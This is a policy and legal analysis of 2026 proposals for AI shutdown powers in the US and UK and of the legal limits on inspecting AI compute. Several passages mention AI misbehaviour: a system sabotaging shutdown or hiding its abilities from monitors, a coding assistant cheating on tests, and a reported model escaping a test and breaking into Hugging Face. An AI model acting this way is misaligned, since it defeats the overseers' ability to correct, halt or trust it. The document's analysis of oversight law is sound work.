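Two legislative proposals from 2026 would require companies to build the means to halt AI and would specify who may order a halt. The AI Kill Switch Act is a bill in the US Congress. New Clause 12 is an amendment that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed to a British cyber security bill. Both are mainly about halts. The British government proposed its own inspection powers in October.

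In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, proposed that compute providers should protect AI systems from attack, keep records that governments may need, check that customers follow the rules, and act against customers who don't. The record-keeping role most resembles wiretapping because it relies on warrants. The enforcement role resembles it less, since the provider would both decide to act against a customer and carry out that decision. The paper set out policy options rather than a draft law, so a legislature that adopted them would still have to decide who could order a halt and where a customer could appeal.

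### What American companies would have to build

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would have 90 days to make rules for the largest AI companies, acting through the director of CISA. The rules would require each company to maintain the ability to:

- stop inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers or actions
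- cut off users' access to the system
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk
- shut the system down

The bill covers a company's system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To be covered, the company must also operate the system, offer it to others, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

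The revenue test could leave out the newest models. It counts income from "such technology" in the year before, and a model released in March earned nothing the previous year, however powerful it is. The Secretary could probably close this gap, because the bill requires annual updates to the definitions of the companies and systems it covers. But this power creates a risk that the Secretary, who also gives the orders, could make more companies subject to them without a new act of Congress, much as the FCC extended CALEA to broadband. The bill does not let the Secretary redefine the incidents that justify an order, so only Congress could widen the grounds for a halt.

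The duty falls on companies that operate models. A cloud company that only rents chips to a developer would have no duties under the bill, but one that sells access to a developer's model through its own service might, if it earned enough from the model. The bill differs from CALEA in an important way, because an AI company would be switching off its own product after it had gone wrong.

The operator is a practical choice because it knows its system well and can stop every copy it runs, in any data centre. The choice works less well in the worst cases, when the operator refuses to act or has lost control of its systems. The Secretary could then fine the operator or ask the Attorney General to sue, but the bill gives no one the power to order the operator's cloud provider to cut it off. The abilities the bill requires also concern models already in use, and none expressly covers stopping a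 training run.

The bill does little to make sure the switch works. It requires no drills, and CISA's standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary and due about three months after the binding rules. A violation caused by a technical defect would not count if the company corrected the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might therefore have a month to repair it without penalty.

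### When the Secretary could order a halt

Before ordering anything, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Neither of them has a veto. The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
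- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only unintended conduct requires that someone has been harmed, so the Secretary could sometimes act before a disaster. The loss-of-control scenario is especially broad. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, described it for Reuters as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend. The definition includes examples, such as a system disobeying instructions in a setting that involves critical infrastructure, but is not limited to them. A coding assistant that cheats on a test instead of fixing a bug could arguably qualify. The main protection against overreaction is a requirement that the response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy"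 of the incident, which would make it hard to justify shutting down a whole model because it cheated on a test.

The ability that companies must maintain is wider than the government's authority to make them use it. A company must be able to suspend a customer who poses a risk of an incident or has broken the terms of service, whereas an emergency order requires an incident that has already happened. Most of the time, then, companies would have the ability to suspend customers but the Secretary would have no authority to order it, just as a telephone carrier keeps the ability to wiretap on days when it has no wiretap orders. The bill's legal limit binds only the government. An AI company could still turn off its own model for its own reasons, subject to its contracts, whereas a carrier has no general permission to listen to its customers.

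The wording leaves some doubt about how firm that limit is. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a system to shutting it down, "that applies when there is evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. A future Secretary might argue that the rules can therefore require companies to slow or suspend a system before any incident occurs. The better reading is probably that the rules can only require companies to be able to do so, because the power to give orders is in a separate subsection with a stricter test. Congress could resolve the doubt by adding one sentence.

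Some supporters already describe the bill as if the looser test applied. In Congressman Ted Lieu's announcement, Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the government's power to act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

### The events behind the bill

Lieu, a Democrat, and his Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, want to fill two gaps. No law now requires the developers of the most powerful models to keep a working means of intervening when a system misbehaves, and the government lacks what Lieu called "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models". One supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, also argued that developers who can shut down their agents will win customers that their competitors can't.

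The sponsors wrote in the announcement that the bill addresses the problems caused by two events from the previous weeks. An OpenAI system had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Commerce Department had also used an export law, "awkwardly" in the sponsors' view, to force Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline because of their hacking abilities.

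The bill fits neither event well. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system in a controlled environment to find its faults. As Broadband Breakfast pointed out, the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. A lawyer for the government could answer that a system loose in another company's network is no longer in a controlled environment. Even if that argument succeeded, an unreleased model could still fall outside the bill, which covers only companies that offer the technology to others.

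The bill's text fits the Anthropic case less well. The Commerce Department acted because of what the models could do, and a dangerous ability is not by itself a covered incident. If the same situation arose after the bill passed, officials might have to use the export law again.

Excluding tests makes sense because companies provoke bad behaviour in them so that they can correct it, and they might test less if they had to report every instance to the government as an incident. Excluding only tests that stay contained would address this concern while still requiring companies to report a system that got out.

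### After an order

A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has complied. CISA must then verify compliance, for example through an audit or an inspection of the company's premises. The Secretary could also issue subpoenas and conduct investigations without an emergency order. The bill thus gives the government some authority to inspect, but does not require companies to build tools for inspection. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

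The government may also learn of an incident late, because a company has 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. Unless officials heard from someone else, a system could be out of control for two weeks before the Secretary had any reason to consider an order.

If the order comes on a Monday morning, the company has until Wednesday morning to petition the Secretary to reconsider. It must obey the order even while its petition is pending. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and if the following Monday passes without an answer, the petition counts as refused. The company may also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order, apparently without petitioning the Secretary first, if it files within 60 days of receiving the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision and has no rule on whether the halt continues while the judges consider the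 case, though federal appeals courts can generally suspend an order in urgent cases.

Refusing to obey could cost up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. At the higher rate, 25 days of defiance would cost $500 million, the minimum a company must have earned from its system in a year to be covered. The Secretary must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing either penalty.

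For each order, Congress would receive a report describing the incident, the action and the company, but the bill sets no deadline for these reports. Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

The House referred the bill, H.R. 9917, to its Homeland Security Committee, where it remained in late November. Lieu's position has improved since he introduced it on July 23. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-ranking post, on November 18, and he starts in January, when the party takes control of the House. He has argued that the bill "can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. If Congress does not pass it in that time, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

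### New Clause 12

The British proposal is Sobel's amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Sobel worked on the amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. Eleven other MPs signed it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, Sobel argued that the harm from AI beyond human control "could rival a nuclear strike", and that Britain was not prepared for this or for coordinated cyberattacks on its infrastructure.

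Passing the clause would not immediately create a power to halt anything. The text in UK Parliament's *Alex Sobel's amendment* (2026) would allow regulations that give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre runs. Any such regulations would have to impose duties on the operators of data centres that train or run AI, including:

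- installing the equipment they need to comply with a direction
- providing secure communication channels for the Secretary of State to use
- holding regular emergency exercises
- reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another before they reopen

This is closer to CALEA than the American bill is, because the duty falls on the company that supplies the computing. A data-centre operator could stop a customer's system even if the customer refused to cooperate. Without a deep inspection, though, it might have to shut down everything the customer runs, or the whole building. The operator also could not reach copies of the model running abroad.

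The Secretary of State would need reasonable grounds to believe that the use or operation of an AI system has caused or contributed to the compromise of an important network or information system, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk". This means a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe and widespread harm to human life.

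The British and American tests would produce different results. If criminals used an AI model to break into the electricity grid's control systems, the British Secretary of State could act before the power failed, because the clause covers attacks that people direct as well as those an AI system carries out alone. The American Secretary might have to wait for deaths or heavy losses, unless the system was also pursuing a goal of its own. If a model had hidden its abilities from its developer's monitoring tools and done nothing else, that would meet the American test at once, but not the British one.

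Both are weak on unreleased models. Sobel's text counts an AI system as "used or deployed" only if it is available to a substantial number of people in the United Kingdom or to essential services. An experimental model that escaped from a test would probably not qualify. Despite the name "last-resort powers", the clause does not require the Secretary of State to try anything milder first. It provides only for a direction to shut down, without the American bill's intermediate steps.

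### Who turns the systems off in Britain

Normally, the Secretary of State would give a direction and the data centre's staff would carry it out. But the regulations could also let the Secretary of State, or someone they designate, close premises and turn systems off. They could do this if they reasonably believed that someone had committed an offence under the clause, was committing one or might be about to.

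The offence is failing to meet the duties in the regulations, which include holding exercises and installing equipment. As the clause is worded, a suspicion that an operator was about to fail to hold an exercise could justify closing its building, even without an emergency. Ministers would probably write narrower regulations, and a court would expect them to use the power reasonably. Still, the clause permits an arrangement that CALEA rules out for taps inside a carrier's switch, where one of the carrier's own staff has to act.

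When officials use these enforcement powers, they must give written reasons and tell the operator of its right to apply to the High Court, which can cancel or change the requirements and order compensation. The clause provides no such right against the original direction to shut down. An operator could still challenge that direction through judicial review, the general procedure for contesting official decisions in British courts, but it would have no express right to compensation. An operator that obeyed immediately might therefore have a less convenient remedy than one that officials suspected of an offence.

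The Secretary of State would have to report a direction and the reasons for it to Parliament within seven days, and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. The debate would let members question the minister in public, but the clause gives them no vote on whether the shutdown continues.

### The House of Lords and the government's reply

The House of Commons passed the bill without Sobel's clause on June 16, 2026, and sent it to the Lords. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs also voted 255 to 77 that day against requiring the government to publish a strategy on reliance on foreign technology.

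Two peers, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, then proposed a revised version of the clause, which appears in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), dated August 21. Their version extends the duties beyond data-centre operators to "AI providers", meaning anyone who makes an AI system available on a substantial scale. Covering both would make it easier to stop one system and leave others running. The revised clause also covers emergencies that arise from any AI system operating from a data centre, which could include an escaped experimental model. Failing to meet the duties would carry a sentence of up to two years in prison.

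The revision introduced a drafting error. The peers inserted the prison terms as a new subsection (6), which moved the officials' enforcement powers to subsection (7), but they did not update later references. As a result, the duty to give reasons and explain the right to go to the High Court applies when officials use "powers under subsection (6)", which now contains only the penalties. That right is the only express route to a judge in the August text, and Parliament's drafters would surely correct the reference before the clause became law.

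Kidron proposed a different kind of control in the same list. The government's AI Security Institute would have to approve certain AI products before companies could offer them in the United Kingdom, after checking that they cannot, for example, evade shutdown or copy themselves without permission. This would amount to routine inspection of every product in the category, with no need to justify inspecting a particular company.

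Peers considered the bill in Grand Committee, where the Lords do not vote, on September 1 and 3, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that they saw emergency shutdown powers as a "vital safety net". Others objected that such powers would not reduce Britain's dependence on foreign technology, as reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026). If a British hospital relies on a model in an American data centre, a switch in Britain can at most cut the hospital's connection, without stopping the model or providing a replacement.

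The government was moving towards narrower powers. On September 4, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. This could mean blocking British users from a model while its data centre keeps running. The bill would also let ministers direct individual companies for national security purposes, so they may gain some authority over data centres even without a kill switch clause. That authority would not come with the drills and equipment that Sobel wanted operators to have ready.

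### Britain's inspection clause

On October 19, the government proposed an amendment of its own. Its stated purpose was to help officials understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and to prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Further regulations would follow after consultation with industry.

Smith (2026) gave a more alarming account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writing that the clause would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. The bill could cover a foreign developer as a "critical supplier" because a British energy company or data centre used its model. The two accounts are compatible, since a government that wants to investigate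 incidents needs some power to demand access. They differ over how far the government could use that power for other purposes, which depends largely on the later regulations.

Smith also objected to the timing, because the amendment arrived at the last stage at which the Lords could make substantial changes. She expected a debate on Monday, October 26, to be the only real opportunity to examine it. The objection is serious because ministers would set the clause's limits afterwards. Members of the Lords had a week to consider a new power of inspection, whereas CALEA's sponsors could point to the long-established Wiretap Act.

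She also argued that regulation already delays British access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11 percent in the European Union, compared with the United States. The figures don't show that inspections would add to these delays, and companies can have other reasons for launching at home first.

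Unlike CALEA, the October clause, as these accounts describe it, would give officials authority to inspect and to require tests before any law obliged companies to build a standard means of inspection. Officials would have to negotiate access with each company, much as the FBI did with companies that CALEA didn't cover. With a developer based in California, they would also depend on the threat of sanctions, because British inspectors cannot simply enter its offices.

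### Compared with wiretapping

The table sets the two shutdown proposals beside American wiretap law, using Sobel's original version of New Clause 12.

| | CALEA and the Wiretap Act | AI Kill Switch Act | New Clause 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who builds the ability** | Telephone and broadband carriers | Companies that operate the largest AI models | Data-centre operators |
| **Who decides to use it** | Normally a judge, at a prosecutor's request | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | The Secretary of State |
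| **On what showing** | Probable cause, a qualifying offence and the inadequacy of other methods | A determination that a covered incident has occurred | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI has contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| **Who activates it** | The carrier's employee | The company | The data-centre operator, or officials who suspect an offence |
| **Who reviews it** | A judge beforehand, and a trial court if there is a prosecution | The Secretary on petition, and a federal appeals court | Parliament by debate, and the High Court if officials use enforcement powers |
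| **Who is told** | The people named in the order, normally within 90 days of its end | Users where practicable, and Congress | Parliament, within seven days |

The largest difference is that in both shutdown proposals a member of the government decides instead of a judge, and the courts review the decision only afterwards, if a company complains. The obvious reason is speed, although whether that justifies leaving out the judge is open to dispute.

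That official would also have a large say in how the ability is designed, a role that CALEA denies to law enforcement agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the rules on what AI companies must be able to do, decide when they must do it, and hear the first appeal. In Britain, ministers would write the regulations giving the Secretary of State the power. Neither arrangement has the division between a technical regulator and a court that applies to American carriers.

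The company's own check is weaker too. The American bill requires a company to confirm that it has obeyed an order but, unlike the rules for carriers, does not require it to verify first that the order is genuine. An intruder who forged an order might get a company to shut down its own service. Sobel's clause is stronger because it requires secure channels and exercises to ensure that operators can receive a direction safely.

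Both proposals are more open than wiretap law, mainly because a widely used AI system can't be shut down secretly. Users would notice within minutes, and journalists soon after. Congress gets only a yearly summary of wiretaps, whereas a British minister would have to defend a specific shutdown in Parliament while it was still recent.

Neither text puts a time limit on a halt like the 30-day limit on a wiretap. Under New Clause 12, the operator would have to complete a review and take preventive measures before reopening. The American bill has no procedure for restarting a system, so a company that had fixed the fault would have to wait for the Secretary to lift the order or for a court to overturn it.

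## What legal process should allow an inspection?

A detective who applies for a wiretap already has a suspected crime and a telephone line to monitor, but an official who oversees AI computing may have neither. Suppose a law required developers to report every training run above a certain size, and one developer did not report a run. The official would have to look for it without knowing which customer was responsible or which of many data centres it was in. No judge could find probable cause against a particular company, because the official would still be trying to find out which company, if any, had broken the law.

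Inspections will miss most of the runs they are meant to find if officials must first have a suspect, but if officials need no justification at all, they can look at any customer's work whenever they like. American courts have dealt with both problems, mostly in two lines of cases, one on records that companies hold about their customers and the other on inspections of buildings and businesses.

### Records that a company holds

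The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures" by the government. To search for evidence of a crime, officers generally need a warrant. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes what officers may search. Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about recorded phone calls, the Supreme Court has held that officials conduct a search when they intrude on a person's reasonable expectation of privacy.

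Under the *third-party doctrine*, people usually lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. The Court applied the doctrine to a bank's copies of cheques and deposit slips in 1976, and to dialled telephone numbers in 1979. A compute provider's record of how many chips a customer rented, and for how long, looks much like these bank and telephone records.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a mobile carrier's records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had used. The Court held that collecting seven days of these records was a search, because the records revealed a great deal about the suspect's life and people who carry a phone can hardly avoid creating them.

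The police in *Carpenter* had a court order but not a warrant. They got the order under the Stored Communications Act, the part of the 1986 privacy law that covers data held by service providers. The Act's three levels of process are a subpoena for basic customer details, a court order for most other records and, normally, a warrant for content. (The Act's text allows a weaker process for some stored content, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for email.) *Carpenter* in effect moved one kind of record from the court-order level to the warrant level.

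The Act covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, so it fits a cloud company much better than CALEA does. But it is less suited to finding an unreported training run. The middle level requires facts suggesting that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation, and failing to file a report with a regulator may not be a crime. The Act also would not cover a company that trains models only in its own data centre, because that company offers no such service to the public.

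### The *Chatrie* decision

The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026. In 2019 a robber had taken $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they got a *geofence* warrant, which required Google to find every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then a wider record of nine users' movements, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

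The justices held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search, even though the police obtained only two hours of location data and got it from a company. They left the appeals court to decide whether the unusual warrant was valid. Five of the six relied on Chatrie's reasonable expectation of privacy. The sixth, Neil Gorsuch, reasoned that the data was Chatrie's property because he could edit it, delete it and keep others out.

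The ruling concerns where people go, which a company's use of chips does not reveal. But the majority compared location records to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A developer's code, data and model fit that description at least as well. Officials will therefore find it harder to argue that customers give up protection for content by putting it in the cloud, though billing records still look more like the bank's cheques.

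Lower courts may disagree about the cases in between. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points out that in 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally cannot expect privacy in unprotected Google searches, which can be very revealing. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, complained that the majority had abandoned the limits the Court had placed on its ruling in *Carpenter*.

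In this case, a company also acted as a check on the police. At the second stage, officers first asked for more data on all 19 users. According to Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion, they shortened the list only because Google insisted. The warrant set no criteria for choosing whom to examine further, and Jackson thought this left the police to make decisions that belonged to a judge.

Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved users' location histories from its own servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. Google could do this because no law required it to remain able to answer them. A capability duty would take that option away from compute providers, so the limits on when officials may use the ability to inspect would matter more.

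### Inspections without a suspect

City housing inspectors check whole neighbourhoods for problems such as bad wiring or blocked exits, and rarely suspect anyone in particular. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant refused to let an inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court upheld his right to refuse but made the warrant much easier to get. A judge can issue one without evidence that the particular home is unsafe, as long as the inspection follows reasonable general standards, such as the age of the building or the time since the last visit. On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*, the Court applied the warrant requirement to business premises.

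The main purpose of an *administrative search* must be something other than ordinary crime control, such as checking that people follow a safety rule. An agency checking whether developers had reported their training runs could probably meet this condition. The FBI would have more trouble doing so if it used the same inspections to collect evidence for prosecutions.

For a few industries, officials do not need a warrant to inspect. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld surprise inspections of junkyards that dismantle cars, a major market for stolen parts. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, surprise inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the rules must make inspections regular and predictable enough to replace a warrant. By 2015 the Court had accepted only four such "closely regulated" industries: selling alcohol, dealing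 in guns, mining and running car junkyards.

It is doubtful that AI computing would qualify as a fifth closely regulated industry. Supporters could argue that it is dangerous, since the Court has asked whether a business poses a clear and significant risk to the public. But courts also look for a history of close regulation, which AI computing doesn't have. In a recent Kansas case, a dog trainer challenged surprise inspections of his kennel, and the Tenth Circuit (2024) sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the business was closely regulated. The trial court decided that it was not, partly because the industry had no long tradition of regulation, according to a summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. Kansas already required such kennels to have a licence, whereas the United States doesn't require one for a data centre to train an AI model.

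### Hotel registers as a parallel

Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, vehicle and payment method, and to keep the information for 90 days. Police could ask to see the register at any time. A hotel owner who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel et al* (2015), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that the city could not punish a hotel for refusing to show police its guest register without first giving it a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand. Hotels still had to keep the register. A police officer could still issue an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form, without probable cause. If the hotel objected, an administrative law judge could decide whether the demand was proper. An officer who thought the owner might falsify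 the register could guard it until the hearing.

Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought that a quick look at a guest register was reasonable without any of this. In his view, random checks made hotels keep honest records. The majority replied that most owners would agree to an inspection anyway, and that police who needed surprise could get a warrant without warning the hotel. The majority also had evidence that the burden on officials would be light, since a 2002 government report had counted about 335 federal powers to issue administrative subpoenas.

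Little concluded in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* that the rule applies to most government inspection programmes. A later Fifth Circuit case from Texas, *Spirit Aerosystems v. Paxton* (2025), supports that reading. A state law required companies to let the attorney general examine their records "immediately", and he used it to demand documents from a maker of Boeing fuselages. The judges agreed that the law as written violated *Patel*. The attorney general usually gave companies several weeks, but that did not make the law constitutional, because he could change his mind at any time. The Texas Supreme Court had meanwhile interpreted the law to include a chance for review, so the federal judges sent the case back.

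For shallow inspections, *Patel* is a closer parallel to compute oversight than wiretapping is. A hotel, like a cloud company, keeps basic records about its customers but mostly does not watch what they do. The law can require the hotel to keep those records without letting officials see them at will, just as CALEA separates the ability to wiretap from the legal authority to do it. Officials can also ask for the register without suspecting any guest.

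The parallel has two weaknesses. The right to object in *Patel* belongs to the hotel, and a hotel that doesn't mind can hand over the register. The guests may never know. The phone companies that gave the FBI records in response to exigent letters could also have objected, but they helped write the letters instead. A compute provider with large government contracts might be just as willing to cooperate, so a law that relied on its objections would give customers little protection.

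The other weakness is that a register contains very little. Police still normally need a warrant to find out what a guest is doing in the room, and the Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk cannot consent to a search of the room on the guest's behalf. A customer's code, data and model are much more like the contents of the room than the entry in the register. *Patel* does not support letting officials see them with only a subpoena.

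### Lu's case against deep inspection

In January 2024, the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have made American compute providers report certain training runs by foreign customers. Providers would have had to report the customer's name, payment details and internet addresses, and to recognise which large models could help with cyberattacks, though the draft did not explain how to identify them. President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the rule a year later. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a note in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, used the draft to work out what the Constitution would allow. The answer depends on what the government asks providers to disclose or do.

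**Usage metrics.** Lu thinks a law could probably require providers to report who used how much computing and when. Providers already record this for their own business, so the records probably fall under the third-party doctrine. The First Amendment's protection against compelled speech is not much of an obstacle either, because courts generally let the government require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is reasonable. But if a law required providers to give an opinion, such as whether a model could be used maliciously, a court might treat that as compelled speech.

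**Encrypted content.** Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let customers encrypt their data and keep the keys. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase, which courts have accepted as a sign that the owner reasonably expects privacy. A provider could argue that customers gave up their privacy by accepting its terms of service. Courts have disagreed about this argument in other cases. None of the three companies explicitly warns customers in its terms that it will monitor their content for law enforcement.

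**Providers as government agents.** The Fourth Amendment does not normally restrict private companies, but it does if a company searches mainly to help the government. Lu mainly compares inspections by compute providers to scanning for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report the images they find but does not make them look, so several appeals courts have treated companies' own scanning as private. If a law required compute providers to examine training runs, it would be harder to argue that those searches were private. Providers do not appear to examine training runs now, and they designed their services to keep their own staff out.

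Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has looked at. If a provider's software flagged a suspicious training run, officials might therefore still need a warrant to look further.

**Forced decryption tools.** If providers cannot read a customer's data, the government might order them to write software that can. Lu argues that this would probably be compelled speech. Courts have sometimes treated encryption code as expression, and a provider that built a way around its own encryption would contradict its public promises. If so, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow method. Lu doubts that a tool affecting every customer could be narrow enough when only a few might be training dangerous models. Those few could also encrypt the data themselves or split the work into smaller pieces to avoid detection.

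Lu recommends limiting any law to objective usage and transaction data, and developing technology that can prove compliance without revealing anything else. Lu acknowledges that regulators would then be able to do less, because they would receive less information.

### Replies to Lu

The law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. On this view, encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and the government may read the message if it can work out the meaning. Lu answers that nobody can work out a modern encryption key from general knowledge. *Chatrie*, which came after Lu's article, makes the dispute less important because the Court protected data that Google could read. A customer's content may now deserve protection whether or not the customer encrypts it.

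If a provider acts for the government, its search has to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, but it can still be legal. Telephone carriers activate taps for the government every day, and this is lawful because a judge has ordered it. Lu's argument about government agents is therefore strong against a law that makes providers scan all their customers continuously, but much weaker against one that makes them stay ready to inspect a customer when a judge orders it.

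The argument about speech is the least certain. Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, both cited by Lu, have argued that code that only performs a function is not speech. Lu responds that encryption also expresses a provider's commitment to privacy. But many product designs express a company's values, and a carmaker could object to fitting seat belts on similar grounds. CALEA is a partial precedent for a duty to build, although it does not require carriers to break encryption when they lack the key. The Apple case might have produced a ruling on the question if the FBI had not found another way into the phone.

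### The Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that the government inspect every advanced model before its release, without having to justify each inspection. His bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on July 21, 2026, would require companies to give the NSA access to a new "frontier" model at least 21 days before putting it on the market. An executive order from June already invites companies to offer similar access voluntarily.

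The bill would require companies to provide a model's weights and the software needed to run it, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding. It would cover models based on what they can do, or could do after modification, and a new board would design the tests. A company that had not complied within seven days of a notice from the Attorney General could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model was available.

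The NSA could not block a release or order changes. It could only share guidance, which the company would be free to ignore. Because of these limits, and because the developer would always know about an inspection, it is easier to defend inspecting without a case-by-case decision. Applying the same rule to every company also prevents officials from singling out one they dislike.

But the NSA would receive a copy of the model's weights, the most valuable thing a developer owns, and no company employee could check how the government used them afterwards, as with the messages collected under Section 702. Strict rules on how long the NSA could keep the weights and what it could do with them would therefore matter more than the rules on getting them.

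The bill might also conflict with *Patel*. King & Spalding found no process in it for settling disagreements over test results. A company could perhaps go to court during its seven days, and because the bill guarantees that time, it would be in a better position than the companies in Texas. An express right to have a judge review the demand before any fine would remove most of the doubt.

The bill would do little to help find an unreported training run, because its duty applies before a company puts a model on the market. A developer that trained a model secretly and used it only internally might never have to tell anyone. AIP's legislative tracker, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), listed no co-sponsors. King & Spalding thought Congress was unlikely to pass Warner's bills in their current form before the session ended.

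### One large unexplained workload

Suppose the reporting law imagined earlier is in force, and a provider notices that a customer who normally rents a few hundred chips has kept 30,000 of them running for three weeks. The regulator has no matching report. The customer might be training a very large model, but it could also be simulating the climate or running a finished model for millions of users. No American statute sets out what should happen next, but the existing cases support a different process for each kind of information.

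| Information | Process | What the regulator must show | Who can object beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage totals, without a name** | A standing reporting rule | Nothing about this customer | Nobody in the individual case, though companies can challenge the rule in court |
| **Customer identity** | An administrative subpoena | The workload is over the limit and matches no report | The provider |
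| **Technical logs** | A judge's order | Specific facts suggesting an unreported training run | The provider, and normally the customer |
| **Code, data and model** | A warrant | Probable cause to believe that the customer broke the reporting law, and a reason why the other steps were not enough | Normally nobody, so the judge has to test the evidence |

Lu considers usage totals the safest information to require. Leaving out customers' names protects those whose large workloads are innocent, but a developer could split a run among three providers and stay under the limit at each. The law could partly prevent this by giving each customer a code that all providers use, which the regulator could link to a name only with a subpoena. A developer willing to set up several companies could still get around this.

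Once the regulator has the customer's name, it should usually ask the customer about the workload. Many cases would end there, with the customer filing a late report or giving a good explanation. The subpoena is still worth having as a separate step, because it requires an official to write down which workload prompted the request. Without that requirement, officials could ask for the names of all customers from one country, or all those working for a political campaign.

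Suppose the customer replies that it is simulating the climate. Logs of power consumption and traffic between machines could help test this, but their legal status is the least clear of the four. Lu would treat usage logs like billing records, but very detailed logs might reveal how a developer trains its models. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house when they measured the heat coming from it, although the special protection of the home was central to that case. Requiring a judge's order is a sensible middle course for now. If courts later decided that such logs deserved full protection, officials would need a warrant, as they have needed since *Carpenter* to obtain a week of phone location records.

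A *Camara* warrant would be too easy to get for inspecting a workload's content. A judge could grant one because the workload was large, and every major AI developer has large workloads. The regulator should need evidence against the specific customer, such as logs that contradict its explanation. The regulator should also have to show that other methods were not enough, as wiretap law requires, because inspecting content, like wiretapping, reveals much more than is needed.

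The regulator should normally serve the warrant on the customer, who holds the encryption keys. The provider would then not have to write a decryption tool, which would avoid Lu's objection about compelled speech. To stop the customer from deleting evidence, the regulator could first have the provider preserve its logs and a copy of the encrypted data. The Stored Communications Act already lets officials make providers preserve existing records for 90 days while the officials apply for an order, much as police may guard a hotel register. In an emergency, the Fourth Amendment allows officials to search without a warrant, and *Chatrie* did not change that.

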